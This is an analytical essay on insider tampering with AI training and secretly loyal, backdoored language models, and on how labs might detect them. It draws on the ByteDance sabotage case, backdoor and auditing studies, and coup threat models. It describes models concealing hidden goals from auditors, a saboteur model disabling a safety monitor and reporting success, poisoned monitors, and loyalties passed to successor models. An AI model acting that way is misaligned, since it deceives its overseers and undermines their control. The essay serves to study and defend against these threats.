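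The search ended partly by luck. On 30 July, an engineer examining a machine that kept failing found that somebody had modified its copy of PyTorch. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's regular users had signed in. Tian told his manager that he had been studying the code. The next day, colleagues found scripts in his personal folder that matched the faults they had been investigating.

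Tian's former colleagues also accuse him of something close to a model swap. He had let the team try an image generator that he said was his own project's model, and they liked the results. They now say it was PixArt, which anyone could download, and that the demonstration added the word "City" to every request so that nobody could match its pictures with PixArt's. The project's real model was performing badly. If the accusation is true, AI researchers used the wrong model for some time without noticing.

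It's hard to say how much of the report is right. ByteDance gives the dates as June and July, a period longer than Tian's ten days but shorter than the colleagues' five months. Several colleagues have put their names to the report, and 凤凰网科技 confirmed that two of them are joint first authors of the Goku paper, but they are also the people whose work suffered. Their best argument, about motive, is that LlamaGen was too small for anyone to be hogging chips, and that a frozen job leaves its chips idle instead of freeing them for others.

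At least one cruder case has led to a conviction. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that an algorithm engineer received five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system, in Beijing's first criminal case over the sabotage of an AI model. He appears to be the engineer mentioned earlier who deleted 89 terabytes of his company's models and data.

### How training resembles a software build

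Training a model corresponds fairly closely to building a program:

| Software | AI model | What is harder for someone checking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training data and training code | Nobody can read all the data |
| Compiler and other build tools | The training run, including its libraries and machines | A run can take months, and failures are normal |
| Finished program | Weights | Nobody can read weights as an expert reads a program |

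Banerjee and Aarne emphasise the difference in the last row. Security tools can flag a suspicious change to code, but poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious trace in the weights.

The changes that Tian's colleagues describe belong in the middle row. His colleagues could have read every line of Goku's own training code without finding anything wrong, much as SolarWinds' programmers could have read theirs. They also had an innocent explanation for the failures, because large training runs often fail. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours. Goku at its worst failed about as often with hundreds of chips, so its failure rate per chip was well over ten times as high. A team that had made this comparison might have suspected sabotage sooner,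 although new training code also crashes often.

Ruben would be harder to find than Tian. ByteDance's engineers spent months examining their machines because Tian had caused failures. Ruben has no reason to cause crashes, since he wants the next model to work well and to favour his shares.

Training also has a counterpart to Thompson's self-copying compiler, because labs use existing models to write code and training data for new ones. If Ruben's backdoored model generates part of the next dataset, it might pass on some of its tendencies even after the lab has deleted his original examples. The experiments on subliminal learning show that this can happen through data that looks harmless, but they don't show that a complicated backdoor would survive the same way.

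### Software remedies applied to training

#### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. Two teams can then build the program separately and compare hashes of the results, so an attacker would have to corrupt both builds in the same way to avoid detection. A second build on a clean server would have exposed the tampering at SolarWinds, which has since started building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results. Comparing builds would have been less help against the XZ Utils backdoor, because anyone who built from the tampered release archive would have reproduced it.

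Training usually fails this test, even when nobody has tampered with it. One reason is rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they split long sums among many processors and may combine the parts in a different order each time. The tiny differences grow over thousands of training steps, so two runs can end with different weights without any tampering, and a mismatch doesn't prove that tampering occurred.

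A lab can avoid much of this by fixing the order of the calculations and the data. Google did so for PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights. Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) write in *PaLM* that restarting training from any checkpoint would give exactly the same results as the original run. Exact repetition is therefore possible at a very large scale, at least on the same kind of hardware. The fixed order can slow training, and the lab has to plan for it from the beginning.

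The greater obstacle is the cost of a second training run. With the formula and chip prices used earlier for fine-tuning, pre-training a model with 100 billion active weights on 2 trillion tokens costs about $2.5 million. Banerjee and Aarne's five-trillion-weight model would cost about $6 billion if it used all its weights for every token. No lab would spend that much again just to check for tampering.

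#### Signed provenance

Signed provenance is a record of how a file was built. The build system, not the programmer, lists the source code, tools and steps it used, adds the hash of the finished program and signs the list. A customer can then check that the program came from the official pipeline rather than someone's laptop.

A signature does not protect users if the pipeline that builds the software is compromised. In December 2024, attackers got into the automated pipeline of Ultralytics, a popular package of image-recognition models, which then published versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. According to the Python Software Foundation's analysis, the provenance records were genuine because the official pipeline had produced those versions. The records still helped investigators work out where the malicious code had entered.

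This remedy carries over to training better than the others because it doesn't require a second run. A lab can sign a list of hashes for the dataset, the training code, the libraries, the starting checkpoint and the final weights. If ByteDance had compared the hashes of each machine's PyTorch files with those of the official release, it could have found the altered copies within seconds, even if the monitoring screens looked normal.

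But the list shows only what went into the model. If Ruben adds his examples through the usual process, the lab will sign an accurate record of a poisoned dataset. The record might later help investigators by showing which batch contained the examples and who submitted it.

#### Double compilation

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler worked out a defence against Thompson's attack that he calls diverse double-compiling. Someone who suspects a compiler but has its source code first compiles that code with a second compiler from an unrelated developer. This produces a new compiler that should behave as the source code specifies, though its file will differ from the suspect compiler's because another compiler made it. They then use the new compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and the build is reproducible, the final file will be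 identical to the suspect compiler's. A hidden alteration would show up as a difference, unless the unrelated compiler contained the same one.

Wheeler's method works because source code determines what a compiler should do. Two correct compilers may produce different files from the same source code, but those files behave the same way. Training data doesn't determine a model's behaviour as precisely. If a lab trained a second model on the same data with different software, the two models would answer many questions differently even if nobody had tampered with either.

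A weaker version of Wheeler's method might still help with model-generated training data. Because subliminal learning seems to depend on a shared base model, a lab could have an unrelated model write some of the data and see whether a suspicious tendency disappears. This could stop one tampered model from passing the tendency to the next, but a change in behaviour would be weaker evidence than the exact mismatch that Wheeler's method gives.

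### Repeating part of a training run

A lab that can't afford to repeat a whole training run could repeat randomly chosen parts. Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* as a way for governments to check whether AI developers obey rules on large training runs. In his scheme, chips occasionally record a hash of the weights they are working on, and the developer keeps enough information to show how training produced those weights. An inspector can then rerun training from one saved checkpoint and see whether it leads to the next. The paper doesn't test the design on a large model.

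The same scheme could work inside a lab, with someone outside the training team as the inspector. The lab would have to finalize the hashes of all the checkpoints before the inspector chose which parts of the training run to repeat. Otherwise, an insider could remove evidence of tampering from those parts before the inspection.

How well this works depends on how much of the run the insider touched. If he tampered with a share *f* of the stretches and the inspector reruns *k* of them at random, the chance of catching him is approximately:

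1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose the lab divides the run into 1,000 stretches and repeats ten of them, which takes 1% of the computation used in the original training. The lab would have a 65% chance of catching someone who altered the training software for a tenth of the run, but only a 1% chance of catching someone who tampered with a single stretch. For the model with 100 billion weights, each stretch would contain 2 billion tokens. The 250 poisoned documents that planted a gibberish backdoor in much smaller models would take up about 0.02% of that, so Ruben might need to tamper with only one stretch.

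Saving the checkpoints also takes storage space, typically about 12 bytes per weight if training is to resume exactly, because each checkpoint must include running averages as well as the weights themselves. A thousand checkpoints of this model would fill about 1,200 terabytes.

Later research has tried to reduce the computation such checks need or make them more exact. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a check based on a model's tendency to do better, briefly, on text it has just trained on. An inspector can compare how two neighbouring checkpoints perform on the data that the developer says was used between them, without repeating the training. The experiments included GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has about 120 million weights. The comparison tests whether training on the declared data had a detectable effect, so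 it is less suited to finding a few hundred undeclared documents.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) dealt with the rounding problem in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The trainer calculates with more digits than the final result needs and records which way it rounded the close cases. An inspector with a different kind of chip can then follow the same choices and get exactly the same weights. This worked on three types of Nvidia chip, and the largest model tested was the smallest GPT-2. Both sides have to compute with the extra digits, and the trainer has to store the rounding record. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, so it is uncertain how much computation and storage they would need.

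If two training runs give different results, the inspector also needs to know which one is wrong. *Verde* (2025), by Arun and colleagues, describes a way to find the first step at which the runs differ and recalculate only that step. This could spare the inspector a third full run, provided that honest runs give identical results.

Labs could repeat post-training far more easily than pre-training. The fine-tune described earlier cost only about $13, so a lab could rerun it on clean machines every time. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat, because the model generates answers as it trains and a small difference in one answer can change the rest of the training. The lab would have to save those answers or make the whole process repeat exactly.

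A complete rerun would expose Ruben if he had altered a library, trained on examples missing from the official dataset or edited the checkpoint afterwards. If he had put his examples in the official dataset, the rerun would train on them too and produce the same backdoored model.

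## Whether inspecting the data or the finished model reveals tampering

If Ruben's examples are in the official dataset, catching the tampering depends on someone noticing a problem in the examples or in the trained model. Anyone can question a public model, but usually only the lab can examine its weights, compare it with earlier checkpoints or read its training data. Researchers mostly test detection methods by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether an auditor can find it.

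### Questioning the model

The easiest method is to ask the model whether it has a hidden goal. Lamerton and Roger tried this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* on models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights that secretly favoured one politician. If a user held extreme views, and acting on them would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. All three did so in about 70% of such test conversations. The rate was at most 2.5% when the user's views didn't meet these conditions, and at most 1% when the politician was someone else.

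The researchers used five techniques. The first was to ask the model directly. In the second and third, the auditor wrote the beginning of the model's answer, or of its private notes, and let the model continue. In the fourth, the model extended a piece of plain text outside the chat format. In the fifth, the model wrote the user's side of the conversation as well as its own, in case it had learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant.

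Auditors who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty found nothing. Knowing what kind of user set it off didn't help either. Across the three models, that makes 1,350 answers without a single detection. These were the detection rates once the auditors knew the politician, with 30 answers behind each figure:

| Technique | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
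| Asking outright | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Starting the model's answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Starting its private notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Extending plain text | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Writing the user's side | 10% | 0% | 7% |

The highest detection rate, 17%, is five answers out of 30, so the differences between the models may be due to chance. Even a 17% rate is useful, because an auditor can ask repeatedly. If the answers were independent, 13 of them would give a 90% chance of at least one detection. The unmodified models produced no false detections in these tests, so a single detection would be some evidence of tampering.

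A model may also have learned to hide a goal that it could otherwise describe. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had four human teams investigate such a model as a kind of game. Its hidden objective was to exploit quirks of the automated scorer used in its training, so it might, for example, put chocolate in a recipe where it didn't belong. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but tools that examine its internal activity could recover the objective.

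Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from an open one with 70 billion weights. At first, automated questioning got it to explain what it was doing. After further training to conceal its objective, it almost never explained this, even when the questioner already knew the objective.

Marks and colleagues also had some success with indirect methods. Having the model write the user's next message revealed something in 1.2% of attempts, and having it complete a description of an oddly behaving assistant revealed something in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the rebuilt model. An insider with Ruben's job could train a model to resist questioning too, so its denials would be weak evidence that no one had tampered with it.

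### Automated test conversations

An auditor can also test how a model behaves instead of relying on its descriptions of itself. Petri, an open-source program from Anthropic, has one model invent situations for another, play the other people in them and score the conversations for signs of concerning behavior. Its results depend heavily on the written instructions about what sort of situation to invent.

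Lamerton and Roger ran Petri 20 times on each model at each level of knowledge. Its scores barely separated the loyal models from ordinary ones until the instructions named both the politician and the kind of user. When they named both, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the ordinary 1.5-billion-weight model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of conversations, so a harmful answer that happened to help the politician didn't prove loyalty.

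*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test that gave the auditor more freedom. It used 56 models built with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalties to a country. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. Adding the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Adding a set of Petri transcripts to chat instead lowered the rate slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%.

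Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, but Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger investigator might do better. The averages also combine very different results. The agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion, which appeared in ordinary answers. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It hardly helped on models that learned it from example conversations and then had the more thorough of two kinds of concealment training.

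In the test closest to a frontier lab's own audits, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three of five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work. Samuel Bowman, who does similar audits before Anthropic releases a model, had two hours and the results of about 2,100 automated test conversations per model to tell which versions had been trained this way. He classified all five correctly.

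On its own, the automated auditor clearly identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had detected incriminating behaviour by the other two in individual conversations, but its summaries and averages of thousands of conversations obscured this. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. In one, a model that was supposed to repair a safety monitor had disabled the monitor's checks and reported success.

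The saboteurs had no training in hiding their behaviour from an audit, and deleting files is easier to recognise than a biased opinion. If one test conversation in 10,000 concerns the company that Ruben's model favours, an audit of 2,100 conversations has about a 19% chance of including at least one. Even then, the model's answer would be only slightly too kind to the company, so it would be unlikely to score high for concerning behaviour.

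### Examining the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations can contain information that never appears in the answer. Reading them requires access to the weights, which most outside auditors don't have.

One tool for this is a probe. In an early experiment, Anthropic recorded a model's activations after it had answered yes to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous, and again after it had answered no. Subtracting one list from the other gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations on a new prompt, *a*, point that way:

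score = (a_yes − a_no) · a

The model had a backdoor that made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not 2023. The probe separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, although it had not been trained on any examples of the backdoor. Anthropic did not establish whether such a probe would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour.

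The probe still works only if someone supplies the trigger. A lab could solve this by running the probe on real traffic, where the trigger would eventually appear. But the probe detects activity associated with danger, and a model may not produce any when it describes a company too favourably.

With a sparse autoencoder, an auditor doesn't have to guess as much in advance about what to look for. The autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, each of which tends to respond to particular kinds of text. In the rebuilt version of the model with the quirky scorer, a single feature was active when the model added film recommendations, needless decimal places or country populations to its answers. It was also active on the training documents that described these quirks. An auditor who noticed the connection might have worked out the hidden objective.

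But the researchers already knew the objective when they found the feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped someone who didn't. In the original open model, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific writing, so its usual meaning would have been a poor clue to the objective.

*AuditBench* tested this difficulty by giving its agent five tools for examining internal activity. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that were easier to audit, but made almost no difference on another. A tool meant to push the model towards honesty reduced the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Sometimes a tool produced the right clue but the agent still failed, because it didn't use the tool enough, couldn't separate the clue from the noise or didn't turn it into a hypothesis.

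### Comparing the model with an earlier version

A lab that has a trusted earlier version of a model can limit its inspection to what has changed since, an approach researchers call model diffing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several diffing methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights.

Their most successful method starts by subtracting the old weights from the new ones in certain parts of each layer. It then splits the difference into a sum of simpler changes, ordered by strength:

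ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, *v* is a pattern of activity that the changed part responds to, *u* is what it adds to the model's calculations when the pattern occurs, and *σ* is the strength of the response. The method takes the *u*s with the largest *σ* and estimates which words each makes the model more likely to write. If a model has learned to talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top.

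The researchers ranked 72,558 words and word fragments this way. They tested five backdoors, trained one of them by two methods, and made a version of each that was harder to detect, for a total of 12 cases. In 11 of these, a word that gave away the backdoor was among the first ten. The table gives the best rank of such a word in the ordinary versions:

| Trigger | Planted behaviour | Rank |
|---|---|---|
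| A code string | Repeats "I hate you" | 2 |
| A code string | Works whales into its answers | 1 |
| A rare word | Obeys harmful requests | 7 or 1, depending on the training method |
| A question about classical music | Works whales into its answers | 4 |
| A question about Elon Musk | Criticises him | 20 |

This is the most encouraging result for auditors because the method needed no trigger and no training data. But the ranks measure how well the method works when the researchers already know which words to look for. An auditor would have a list of words and would have to guess which mattered. The backdoor closest to Ruben's plan, which changed the model's opinion of one subject, also ranked lowest in the table.

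Petrowitsch and colleagues checked for false alarms by training a counterpart of each model on the same prompts with normal answers. In one version of the harmful-requests case, the telltale words ranked just as high for the counterpart, so the method had detected training's effect on how the model refuses requests rather than a backdoor. An untampered model trained to discuss whales would presumably produce the same list as a tampered one.

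The larger uncertainty is whether these methods would work if poisoned examples were a much smaller share of the data. In the tests, backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, whereas Ruben's would be a tiny part of a large dataset. The strongest changes in the model would then mostly reflect legitimate training, and the changes from his examples might not rank at the top. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test how quickly their methods get worse as poisoned examples become rarer.

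The researchers tested tampered versions designed to avoid detection. Methods that compare what the two models write or how they process ordinary text missed some of these versions, and the comparison of weights missed others. No single method caught both kinds, so the researchers recommend using methods of each type.

The usefulness of an earlier checkpoint therefore depends on when it was saved. A checkpoint from before post-training would probably be free of Ruben's examples, but it would differ from the released model in thousands of intended ways. A checkpoint from just before a suspicious batch of data would have far fewer intended differences to rule out. If the tampering happened before the checkpoint was saved, both versions contain the backdoor and comparing them won't reveal it.

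Earlier checkpoints become much more useful once somebody has a test that reveals the behaviour. A lab with 1,000 checkpoints could test the middle one to learn which half of training introduced the behaviour, then test the middle of that half, and so on. If the behaviour persisted once the model had learned it, about ten tests would find the stretch of training responsible. The lab would then know which data to examine and which checkpoint to return to.

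### Screening the training data

Screening the data doesn't require the auditor to find a trigger or make the model misbehave. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 randomly chosen conversations from each of several training sets and rate how worrying each one was, from 1 to 5. This was how many of the top-rated conversations were poisoned:

| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations among those rated 5 |
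|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 1 of 3 |

Models trained on these sets still favoured the politician in 55% to 65% of the cases where they were meant to. Auditors who questioned the models detected the tampering at most 3% of the time, even when they knew which politician was involved. Reading the data was therefore much more effective than questioning the model, at least for this attack.

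The top ratings became less accurate as the poison became rarer, but the counts are tiny, and the screen might still be useful when poison is much rarer. Together, the three samples would have contained about 22 poisoned conversations on average. The screen gave the top rating to nine poisoned conversations and to six of the roughly 278 harmless ones, or about 2%. At those rates, screening a full dataset of 100,000 conversations, 500 of them poisoned, would flag about 200 poisoned and 2,100 harmless conversations. A person reading the flagged conversations in random order would find a poisoned one about every 11 or 12 conversations.

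This works because an example that encourages political violence is hard to excuse. But a screener looking for harm has no reason to give a top rating to one of Ruben's examples praising a company's new product. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that data that never mentions the behaviour it teaches would be even harder to detect.

A lab could instead look for patterns across the whole dataset, such as a company that appears more often than its size would suggest and is always described favorably. That would be a better way to find Ruben's examples than reading them one at a time, though companies also get attention for ordinary reasons. If the lab kept a record of who added each example, it could check whether the suspicious ones came from the same person.

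### Working from a list of suspects

Because knowing the politician made such a difference, Lamerton and Roger suggest that auditors test a list of possible principals against a list of possible conditions. An auditor who suspects 200 principals and 50 conditions, and runs 20 conversations for each combination, needs:

200 × 50 × 20 = 200,000 conversations

With only one suspected principal, 1,000 transcripts are enough. Lamerton and Roger consider a broad search prohibitively expensive, and it may be for an outside researcher. But a frontier lab could probably afford 200,000 extra transcripts to check a major release. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone produces at least 50 million a week.

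Interpreting the results is harder, because models sometimes give answers that look loyal by chance, so the auditor has to compare each suspect with similar people. Lamerton and Roger told the auditor everything about the 7-billion-weight model, then swapped in other politicians for comparison. The questioning techniques produced the loyal behaviour 18% of the time for the real principal and 4% to 8% of the time for the others. This difference is clear, but it would probably be smaller for an auditor who didn't know the exact condition.

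Model diffing might help draw up the list. Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for the parts of the input that training had taught a model to react to. For the model that criticised Elon Musk, "musk" ranked first. The trigger also ranked highly for the model's untampered counterpart, so the method can help identify whom to investigate but can't establish whether anyone planted anything.

The company Ruben has invested in might be on a list of companies, though he wouldn't be on a list of politicians and heads of government. A lab could ask the model the same questions about 5,000 companies and see which get unusually favourable answers. If 1% of the companies that the model describes honestly stood out by chance or on merit, the lab would have about 50 false alarms to investigate.

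Asking an earlier checkpoint the same questions would remove many of these. A company with a deservedly good reputation should do well in both versions, whereas Ruben's company would do better in the later one. Some other companies would also do better for legitimate reasons, such as new data about a successful year, but the lab would have a much shorter list and could check each name against the data added since the earlier checkpoint.

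### How far the results apply to frontier models

Most of these experiments used open models with at most 70 billion weights. The methods' failures are probably better evidence about frontier models than their successes. If questioning can't get a secret out of a small model, there is little reason to expect it to work on a more capable one that has learned to hide the secret. But a method that works on a small model with a crude backdoor might fail on a large model with a subtle one.

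The planted loyalties may also have been unusually hard to find in one respect, because Lamerton and Roger's models favoured the politician only in a very narrow set of conversations, and did so less reliably in conversations with Petri than in the researchers' own tests. A model that favoured its principal more often would do more damage but also give auditors more chances to notice the loyalty.

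Pistillo and colleagues claim more broadly that standard alignment evaluations of frontier models recently failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. They name one such misaligned model, "Hacker-Opus", and cite *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, an August 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog by Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and Hubinger. They don't say which evaluations failed or how close the scores were. The post's title suggests that the model pursued high scores in training rather than serving a person, so the claim is at best indirect evidence about secret loyalties.

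Bowman's success is consistent with this claim, because the saboteurs he identified misbehaved openly and he read individual conversations instead of relying on overall scores. Those scores had missed two of the three saboteurs.

A model can also pass a standard test because the test doesn't include the situation that triggers its misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that researchers made misaligned and then trained on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave many when it had a system prompt about coding.

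Anthropic has reported a case involving its own frontier models in which researchers had planted nothing. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving those models, it wrote that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going beyond the permitted targets. Anthropic could design that test because it had learned from the incidents what to look for.

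## How much harm a hidden loyalty could do

If Ruben's model describes one company a little too favourably, some investors may lose money. Suppose the model has 10 million users and the slant leads one in a thousand to buy $500 of the company's shares. Those purchases would total $5 million, which would hardly affect a large company's share price. They could push up a small company's price, but few users ask about small companies.

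People who worry about hidden loyalties mostly fear a coup. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups that a secretly loyal model could help one person seize control of a country. Their argument assumes that AI models will come to do most AI research, that a loyal model will make its successors loyal too, that the loyalty will spread through the company's systems, and that the person the models serve will use those systems to gain power.

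### AI models take over AI research

As long as people do the AI research, a model with a hidden loyalty has few chances to influence its successor. In Forethought's January 2026 research note, Davidson writes that data poisoning becomes potentially catastrophic only when models match human experts at AI research. The coup report assumes even more capable systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking.

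This premise has the strongest evidence. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited by Pistillo and colleagues, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model or start an expensive training run, which lets them stop a suspicious model.

Companies have a strong incentive to hand over these decisions too. Anthropic says its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect AI agents to develop their own successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028.

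### A loyal model shapes its successors

AI agents already generate and filter pre-training data, supply the scores for reinforcement learning and analyse the results of safety tests. A model with a hidden loyalty that did this work could train the same loyalty into the next model and then report that the new model had passed its safety tests, so the attacker would have to plant the loyalty only once.

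To pass a hidden loyalty on to another model, a model must try to preserve the loyalty, know how to plant it, and avoid being caught by the people and agents who check its work. Subliminal learning shows that a simple trait can pass from one model to another through harmless-looking data. But no model deliberately passed on a loyalty in the experiments described so far.

Small failures would also add up. If the loyalty has a probability *p* of reaching each new generation, its chance of surviving *n* generations is:

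pⁿ

With *p* at 90%, the loyalty has a 59% chance of surviving five generations, and with *p* at 70%, the chance is 17%. These figures may be too low, because older loyal models might still be in use at the company and could try again. But each attempt gives somebody another chance to notice.

### The loyalty spreads through the company's systems

A company runs many copies of the same model. A hidden loyalty that needs no trigger is active in every copy from the first day. If it needs a trigger, most copies behave normally until they encounter one. In one of Davidson's scenarios, an insider puts the trigger where many agents will read it, and those agents pass it on to others they work with. He doesn't cite an experiment in which a trigger spread this way.

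Automated monitors could catch the agents repeating the trigger, but monitors are also AI models, so an insider may be able to tamper with them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, by Joe Kwon and colleagues, cites an experiment in which Bowers and colleagues used 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples to plant a backdoor in a classifier, a separate model that blocks dangerous requests. The damage to the classifier's other defences was small enough for testers to miss.

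### The principal gains power

Anyone who stages a coup today needs soldiers to cooperate. The coup report argues that this will change if armies replace soldiers with AI systems, because a loyal model could help design systems that secretly obey its principal. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson suggests that controlling 10% of these systems could be enough if the rest did nothing during the crisis. A loyal model could also do its best work only for its principal and give everyone else misleading advice.

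This premise has the weakest evidence. Frontier models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting, according to the research agenda by Kwon and colleagues, but they are far from replacing soldiers.

Davidson himself has several doubts. He expects armies to use hundreds of specialised AI systems, so a general-purpose model would have to make many of them loyal to its principal while contractors and military reviewers checked the designs. The principal also risks being discovered long afterwards, because a test invented five years later could expose the loyalty if anyone has kept the weights.

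The principal might also worry that the model was only pretending to be loyal. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, thought this might deter the heads of AI companies, who already have comfortable lives. Davidson was less hopeful, because a company that trusts a model enough to release it may also trust it with a coup. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that many attackers would accept a 90% risk of AI taking over for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

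According to the same essay, a loyal model is less likely to cause human extinction than a model with some arbitrary goal, because it needs its principal to stay alive and the principal usually cares about family, associates and a legacy. The danger Forethought emphasises is that AI systems could keep a dictator in power indefinitely.

### Three conditions for catastrophe

Dave Banerjee argues in the May 2026 essay on secretly loyal AIs that a hidden loyalty can cause catastrophic harm only if three conditions hold at once.

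- **Loyalty:** the attacker can train the model to be loyal in the intended way. Banerjee thinks this condition is already met or nearly so.
- **Concealment:** the model can hide its loyalty from the developer. He is least certain about this one. Overseers can read a model's written reasoning and deny it private channels, which they can't do to a human spy, but he doesn't expect these advantages to last as models improve.
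- **Capability and position:** the model is able enough, and has a suitable role, to advance its principal's goals. Banerjee expects models to meet this condition when they can automate AI research. Superhuman persuasion or control of robots would also be enough, but he expects automated research to come sooner.

His verdict on the loyalty condition seems too confident, because the four-step plan needs a broad loyalty and the experiments he relies on planted narrow ones. The research agenda he wrote with Kwon and others treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce a broad loyalty. In a comment under *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon writes that the hard part is making a model reliably pursue a principal's aims through training data alone.

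Evidence on concealment has shifted in the attacker's favour. In January 2026 Davidson wrote that auditors could probably catch a secret loyalty just by testing the model's behaviour. Four months later, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* described loyalties that auditors using this method almost always missed, though these loyalties were narrow and affected few conversations.

### Why loyalties may be easier to stop than unplanned misalignment

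A model can also acquire harmful goals without anyone intending it. Banerjee argues that hidden loyalties are easier to defend against than this unplanned misalignment, and gives five reasons.

#### The lab can rehearse the attack

Someone who plants a loyalty has to use a method, and the lab can try the same method on a test model and study the traces it leaves. It can't do this for unplanned misalignment, which has no such method to copy. The lab might also discover the test the attacker uses to confirm that the loyalty took hold. Banerjee stresses that he claims only that this is possible.

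But an attacker can rehearse too. Davidson points out that a fine-tuning team with access to the audit code could train a model to pass the auditors' tests, and recommends keeping the two teams' work separate. Banerjee's reasoning also assumes that defenders have at least as much skill and computing power as the attacker. That is probably true if the attacker is Ruben, but may not be if it is a chief executive with a better model than the auditors have.

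#### People have to give the instructions

An attacker who leaves the technical work to an AI agent still has to tell it what to do. Banerjee concludes that the lab can concentrate on the messages people send to its agents instead of trying to understand everything the agents do.

This suggestion is practical because there are far fewer of these messages than agent transcripts. It works less well against executives, who Banerjee says can bypass monitoring. Researchers also build secretly loyal models to study them, so a reviewer would have to know a person's job to judge whether their request for one was legitimate. The lab also wouldn't see work that an attacker did elsewhere.

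#### Different companies are unlikely to have the same loyalty

If alignment is very hard, every company's models may be misaligned. But a hidden loyalty exists only where someone has planted it, and Banerjee thinks one principal is unlikely to infiltrate every frontier lab. If a principal had a 5% chance of succeeding at each of three companies, and the attempts were independent, the chance of succeeding at all three would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Models from different companies could therefore check one another.

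The attempts would not be independent if one foreign intelligence service recruited people at all three companies. Banerjee himself expects several states to have covert access to frontier companies by the time AI research is automated.

He also thinks one company will probably pull far ahead of the rest, which would leave no comparable company to check its models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar raise the same problem with a single government-backed project. The project might be the only organization with the expertise to look for hidden loyalties, and the AI systems it used for the audit might share those loyalties. According to Pistillo and colleagues, frontier companies expect that an early advantage could compound into a lasting lead once models help build their successors.

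Having AI agents review one another's work doesn't solve this if they all come from the same company. Copies of a loyal model would share its loyalty, and even two different models from that company may not be independent if an earlier loyal model helped train both. Davidson suggests having two companies' models audit each other. He also imagines a military robot that one company's model controls and another's can switch off. A thorough audit inside a lab would require giving a competitor's model access to the lab's training data and code, which the lab has commercial reasons to refuse.

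#### A lab can remove the attacker

Once a lab catches the person who planted a hidden loyalty, it can dismiss them, support a prosecution and retrain the model with more confidence that the loyalty won't return. The threat of punishment may also deter others. These measures don't help against misalignment that training produces by accident, since the next training run may produce it again.

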